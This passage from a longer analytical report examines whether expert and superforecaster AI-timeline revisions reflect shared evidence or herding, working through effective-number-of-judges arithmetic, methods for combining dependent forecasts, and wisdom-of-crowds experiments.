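| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Two separate surveys would have shown only the small rise in the averages. The panel tracked the same people, and about 40 of them moved sharply up while about 29 moved sharply down. If large moves in each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Smaller changes account for part of the rise in the averages.

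The opposing moves don't prove independent thinking, because people who herd toward an average also move in both directions, with high estimates falling and low ones rising. Interpreting the moves requires knowing where each person's estimate started. If most of the estimates that fell began well above the average and most of those that rose began well below it, the moves would look like herding, or like the ordinary random variation that occurs when people answer a difficult question twice.

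Two of the results may be signs of convergence. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The institute had published the earlier answers in the meantime, so a superforecaster could have read the experts' answers and moved toward them. Equally, the superforecasters may have started too low and learned more from the same nine months of AI progress.

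The panel's results can't distinguish shared evidence from herding because every participant had access to both the news and the published forecasts. The organisers could test for herding by showing the earlier results to a random half of the participants before asking again. Both halves would have seen the same AI progress, so any extra movement toward the consensus in the half shown the results would be due to the influence of other people's forecasts.

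The wording of a question can also introduce some conformity. The Forecasting Research Institute used agreement by more than half of the panel that AGI exists as the test of whether it has arrived. It asked for the probability that this will happen before 2100, and in what year. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. Participants have to consider their colleagues' opinions as well as AI, so agreement among them is harder to interpret than agreement about a test score.

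The panel will become much more useful over time, because many of its forecasts can be checked against what happens. In the same spring survey, participants forecast the longest software task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Once enough questions like this have resolved, the organisers will be able to check whether participants' revisions predict their errors and whether those closest to the consensus had moved too far toward it.

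### Verdicts for 2022 and 2023

| Test | Can it be run for 2022–2023? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which groups moved | Partly | Metaculus users began to move before Cotra's announcement; the rest of the order fits both shared evidence and influence |
| Early testers of GPT-4 against everyone else | No, for lack of dated estimates | None |
| Size of the move against the size of the surprise | Partly | Metaculus users moved mostly as the evidence would suggest; machine-learning authors moved late, which fits either explanation |
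| Spread of extinction estimates | Yes | No narrowing, so strong herding toward the average is unlikely; mild herding remains possible |
| Spread against the number of forecasters | No, for lack of suitable changes in the number | None |
| Anonymous against signed answers | No, for lack of an experiment | None |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression | No for HLMI and catastrophe, for lack of outcomes | Scattered results on AI test scores point in different directions |
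| Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati's *S* | No for HLMI and catastrophe, for lack of outcomes | None; the errors on many test scores and milestones were also too one-sided for it to work |

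## How many independent judges remain when estimates move together

There is too little evidence from 2022 and 2023 to show how much researchers copied one another. But an outsider can still ask how many separate opinions 50 similar estimates are worth, because that depends on how strongly the 50 people tend to be wrong in the same direction, whatever the reason.

### The effective number of judges

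Suppose *n* people each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Each estimate contains one error that everyone shares and one that belongs to that person alone:

estimate = truth + common error + private error

The common error might come from a report that everyone has read, and a private error from one person's odd assumption about chip prices. We assume that everyone is equally accurate, that the private errors are unrelated to each other and to the common error, and that neither kind of error makes estimates too early or too late on average over many such questions. *C* is the variance of the common error (its average squared size), and *P* is the variance of each private error.

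1. One person's estimate has an error variance of *C* + *P*.
2. Averaging *n* estimates makes the private errors largely cancel out but leaves the common error as it was, so the average has an error variance of *C* + *P*/*n*.
3. The error correlation between any two people, *ρ*, is the common error's share of the total, *C*/(*C* + *P*).
4. The average of *m* fully independent people, each as accurate as the members of the group, would have an error variance of (*C* + *P*)/*m*.
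5. Setting this equal to the variance in step 2 and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of limit for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that dependent sources are worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly as the number of sources grows.

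| Error correlation | 10 judges | 50 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling is 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.4, going from 50 forecasters to 1,000 adds less than a tenth of a judge.

The spread of the answers doesn't show the forecasters' common error, because that error shifts all the answers together. Suppose each of 50 forecasters is typically off by 20 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Their answers would have a standard deviation of about 15 years, and dividing that by the square root of 50 suggests that their average is accurate to about 2 years, when it is typically off by about 13. The confidence intervals in the AI Impacts surveys have the same limitation, because they describe only how much the average would change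 with a different sample of researchers. They would stay narrow even if the whole profession were wrong by decades.

### Moving together and being wrong together

Only the correlation between judges' errors belongs in the formula, and that correlation can be zero even when the judges agree closely. For example, two weather forecasters might work in a city where the temperature varies over the year with a standard deviation of 8°C, and each might typically be off by 2°C, for unrelated reasons. Their forecasts would have a correlation of 0.94 because both predict warm summers and cold winters, but averaging them would reduce error as much as averaging the estimates of two independent judges.

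Forecasters can also all revise by the same amount without becoming less accurate. Suppose five people forecast scores of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 on a test where AI will score 70. A new model comes out and all five add 25 points. The error of their average falls from 30 points to 5, because all five forecasts were too low and the shared revision corrected most of that error. If AI were instead going to score 20, the same revision would raise the error from 20 points to 45. We therefore can't tell from the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI forecast whether machine-learning researchers became more or less accurate as a group.

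A group's effective number of judges can fall while its estimates become more accurate. Suppose 50 forecasters share an error that is typically 10 years, and each also has a private error that is typically 20 years. Their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and their effective number is 4.6. They then all read a good report on computing costs, which halves their private errors but leaves the shared one unchanged. The correlation rises to 0.5 and the effective number falls to 2.0, although each person's typical error has dropped from 22 years to 14 and the group average has improved slightly. The effective number measures how much more accurate the group average is than a single member's estimate, so it falls when the members improve much more than the average does.

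### Ten updates on one release

If ten people each triple their odds of catastrophe after reading the same scores in the same way, the correct factor for an outsider is still 3. Averaging the ten factors gives that answer, but multiplying them counts the same evidence ten times and gives 59,049.

The right answer can lie anywhere between these two. If each person's factor of 3 combines a factor of 2 from the release, which all ten saw, with a factor of 1.5 from private experience, the outsider should multiply by 2 once and by 1.5 ten times, for a total factor of about 115. Averaging the ten estimates would lose most of this information.

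People may also read the same evidence with some error. If those errors are normally distributed and every pair is equally correlated, the outsider should use a factor of 3 raised to the power of the effective number. With ten people and a correlation of 0.4, the effective number is 2.2 and the factor is about 11.

| What lies behind ten people's tripled odds | Combined factor | Outsider who started at 10% |
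|---|---|---|
| One release, read the same way by all | 3 | 25% |
| Readings with an error correlation of 0.4 | 11 | 55% |
| A shared factor of 2 and ten private factors of 1.5 | 115 | 93% |
| Ten unrelated pieces of evidence | 59,049 | 99.98% |

An outsider who knows only that ten people raised their estimates from 10% to 25% can't tell which row applies. Learning why those people raised their estimates would help far more than getting an eleventh estimate.

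### Why people who never talk make the same errors

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, trace the correlation between two judges to five factors. Two describe the evidence: how many cues, or pieces of information, are available and how strongly the cues correlate with one another. The other three are how far the judges differentiate between cues, how they weight them and how reliably they judge. The correlation between cues is central among the five.

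When the errors in different pieces of evidence are correlated, studying more evidence can make forecasters more accurate but also more alike. Suppose two forecasters each average five pieces of evidence and have none in common, but the errors in any two pieces have a correlation of 0.5. The forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.5 if each had used a single piece.

AI researchers often rely on evidence from the same few models. One may follow exam results while another follows programming tests, but if the models' training data included some questions from both tests, both researchers would overrate the models.

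### Combining estimates that share information

Palley and Soll devised a way to correct for shared information in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). They ask each person for two numbers, a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, but a widely read report estimates 2060. Each forecaster also has private evidence, which on average points to the true year, and gives it the same weight as the report. The average forecast is then 2050, however many people take part, because the same report makes up half of every forecast.

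When a forecaster guesses what others will say, she knows that they have read the report too. She has to guess at their private evidence, and her best guide is her own forecast. The guesses therefore average halfway between 2060 and 2050, which is 2055. People expect others to be closer to the report than they really are, and this gap shows which way the report is pulling. The simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, moves the average by the same distance in the opposite direction:

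corrected forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess) = 2050 − 5 = 2045

This halves the error. Moving by twice the gap would give exactly 2040, but only because the forecasters weighted the report and their own evidence equally, which an outsider wouldn't know. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction than the minimal pivot. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley) tested the minimal pivot in three experiments, two of them with real-world forecasts, and concluded that it can significantly outperform the plain average.

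Pivoting can't remove an error that is also present in everyone's private evidence. It would also work poorly on Metaculus, where users can look up the crowd's forecast instead of guessing it. The 2023 AI Impacts survey did ask some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical researcher, but the formula can't use an answer such as "a moderate amount".

An outsider who knows which forecasters resemble each other can weight their estimates unequally. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) gives a general model for this. Suppose nine forecasters from one circle have an error correlation of 0.8 with each other, and a tenth person, equally accurate, makes unrelated errors. A plain average gives the tenth person 10% of the weight, while the best weighted average gives 45%. The effective number of independent judges rises from 1.5 to 2.2. The circle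 alone could not reach 2.2 even with a thousand more members.

The simplest remedy is to collect people's opinions before they see each other's. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested this on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. The experimenters restricted what randomly selected users could see about randomly selected stocks, and the resulting independent forecasts gave a more accurate consensus. Estimize made its platform "blind" from November 2015.

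### Whether influence makes a group less accurate

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who sat at separate computers in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198), and earned money for answers close to the truth. They answered each question five times in a row, and between rounds they saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

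Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the differences between the students' guesses but did not significantly reduce the group's error. They used logarithms so that a few huge guesses would not dominate the average. After the students saw the other answers, the correct answer lay closer to the edge of the group's range than before. The students also became more confident, although their closer agreement did not mean they were more accurate.

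It doesn't follow that influence made the students worse. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the group average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

In the test-score example, before the five people revised their forecasts, the group's squared error (900) equals the average individual squared error (950) minus the variance of the forecasts (50). If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Farrell later reanalyzed the Zurich data and confirmed that the individuals in that study had.

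*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called the group result surprising, because earlier research had found that feedback about other people's answers or arguments improved accuracy. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then ran a much larger experiment, published in 2017 and included as a chapter in Becker (2018), *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, then revised their own answer twice.

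In networks where everyone had equally many connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but the error of the group average also fell by 10%. A control group, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, showed no such improvement. The error probably fell because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less, and so pulled the others toward them. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

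Other networks had one central person whom many others could see. The error of the group average fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The central people were picked at random, whereas AI researchers choose whom to follow, presumably partly for their knowledge. But Clarke's survey suggests that they also concentrate on a few people, so a mistake by one of those people could affect many forecasts.

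Becker's figures also give a rough estimate of the error correlation. In a large group, this correlation is approximately the squared error of the group average divided by the average squared error of its members. Before anyone had seen another answer, the average of 40 strangers looking at a jar was typically off by 0.69 standard deviations. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have been off by less than 0.16. The correlation was therefore about 0.3, which made the 40 people equivalent to about three independent judges. After two rounds of influence, they were equivalent to slightly fewer than two, although their average had improved.

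Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) later found that equal networks are not always better. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich and candy-jar studies. Equal influence worked better when the first answers followed a roughly normal distribution, but concentrated influence worked better when a few answers were enormously too high. Those few answers greatly raise a plain average, whereas a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one of them. AGI timelines have this kind of long tail, since some people expect to wait centuries, but taking the median is a much easier way for an analyst to limit its effect than concentrating influence.

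Discussion doesn't always bring AI forecasters' estimates closer together. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, teams spent months comparing arguments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts, of whom there were only nine. Several teams cited Cotra's report or Karnofsky's forecasts. Some also gave the recent shift in other people's forecasts as a reason to expect AI sooner, which risks counting the evidence behind that shift twice.

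### Common errors in forecasts that have resolved

Forecasts with known outcomes are the only direct evidence of errors that forecasters share. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
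|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four questions, so combining their forecasts would not have removed the error. But the four results are hardly separate evidence of a shared error, because fast progress in language models explains them all. The institute also highlighted the questions with the biggest surprises, which are naturally the ones where most people made the same mistake.

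The two groups also shared errors on climate technology, but there they expected too much progress. For example, superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants were not cautious about every technology.

But the participants' errors differed substantially. Across all resolved questions, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores, which would have been impossible if everyone had made the same mistakes.

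Metaculus users made a similar mixture of errors in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that users had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These shared errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the pooled result showed no sign of bias.

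Prieto also found that questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate answers, at least between 25 and 100 forecasters. If forecasters' errors were unrelated, four times as many people should roughly halve the error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent forecasters would rise only from 3.0 to 3.3, which is too small a change to notice. The finding fits the idea that Metaculus users share many errors, but it's weak evidence, since popular questions may also be harder and 25 people may already be enough.

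Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey were mostly about right on benchmarks, but they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached. Epoch AI reports that they also overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The revenue forecasts show that people can make the same error without copying each other. The survey form gave the companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the number on the form by two or three, so the outdated number lowered all their answers. But even three times the correct figure would have been $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, so respondents also underestimated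 how fast revenue would grow.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that three of its own staff did particularly well on cybersecurity scores and public concern, two questions where the crowd was clearly wrong. Some people evidently avoided the common errors, but these three worked together, so they can't be counted as three independent judges.

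### A range for AI forecasters

The formula can be adapted to people who defer. Suppose everyone in a group takes their estimate from one of several equally accurate sources whose errors are unrelated. If a fraction *s* of the group's total weight rests on a source, that source contributes *s*² times its error variance to the variance of the average. The effective number of sources is therefore

1 / (sum of the squared shares)

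Five sources with equal weight count as five. If one has 80% of the weight and the others have 5% each, the five count as about 1.5.

Clarke's summary of the survey on deference gives the order of the sources and their rough ratios. These illustrative shares match that pattern: 24% each for Ajeya Cotra and respondents' own inside views; 8% each for Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky; and 4% each for five others, including MIRI and Cotra's report. The number of independent judges these shares imply depends heavily on whether people whose views rest on similar arguments are merged, as Clarke did with the groups around Open Philanthropy and MIRI, and on whether inside views are really independent.

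The sources also read the same papers and saw the same releases. If their errors have correlation *r*, the effective number becomes 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × sum of squared shares). The last column below uses *r* = 0.3, roughly the correlation among the strangers looking at candy jars.

| How the sources are counted (illustrative shares) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named source separate, every inside view separate | 11 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
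| Similar sources merged, every inside view separate | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Similar sources merged, inside views drawn from the same sources | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The figures in the first column are too high because they assume that the sources' errors were completely unrelated, which is hard to believe. The other two columns suggest that a large group of people following AI timelines in late 2022 was worth as few as two independent judges or as many as five or six. If a single forecaster is typically off by 20 years, the group's average would be off by about 9 to 15 years.

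This range is a guess supported by some arithmetic. The correlation among leading forecasters could easily be above 0.3, since they had read one another's work. The true number of independent judges probably also differs between questions. The 2025 survey's median was nearly exact on FrontierMath but missed revenue by half, so its respondents probably shared much less error on FrontierMath than on revenue.

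### Why nobody can measure this for catastrophe

To measure how correlated people's errors are, an analyst needs their errors on many comparable questions, but AI catastrophe is a single event. Estimates of 5% and 50% would both be too low if it happened and too high if it didn't, so any group would seem to have erred in the same direction, even if its members had made their estimates independently.

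A better standard would be the probability a perfect reasoner would give on today's evidence, but nobody can observe that, even after the event. The usual alternative is to judge people by their record on other questions. This gives little help in deciding whose p(doom) to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

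Errors about catastrophe could well be more correlated than errors about test scores. Estimates of the risk depend on a few arguments about how advanced AI would behave, and a flaw in one of these would affect everyone who accepted it. But in the institute's 2023 project, the median estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups differed by a factor of more than a hundred. At least one group must be badly wrong, and their errors must differ. A mixed group therefore has some protection against shared error that a group of only safety researchers, or only superforecasters, would lack.

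More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The answers will help measure shared errors in timelines, but they will not directly test anyone's probability of catastrophe.
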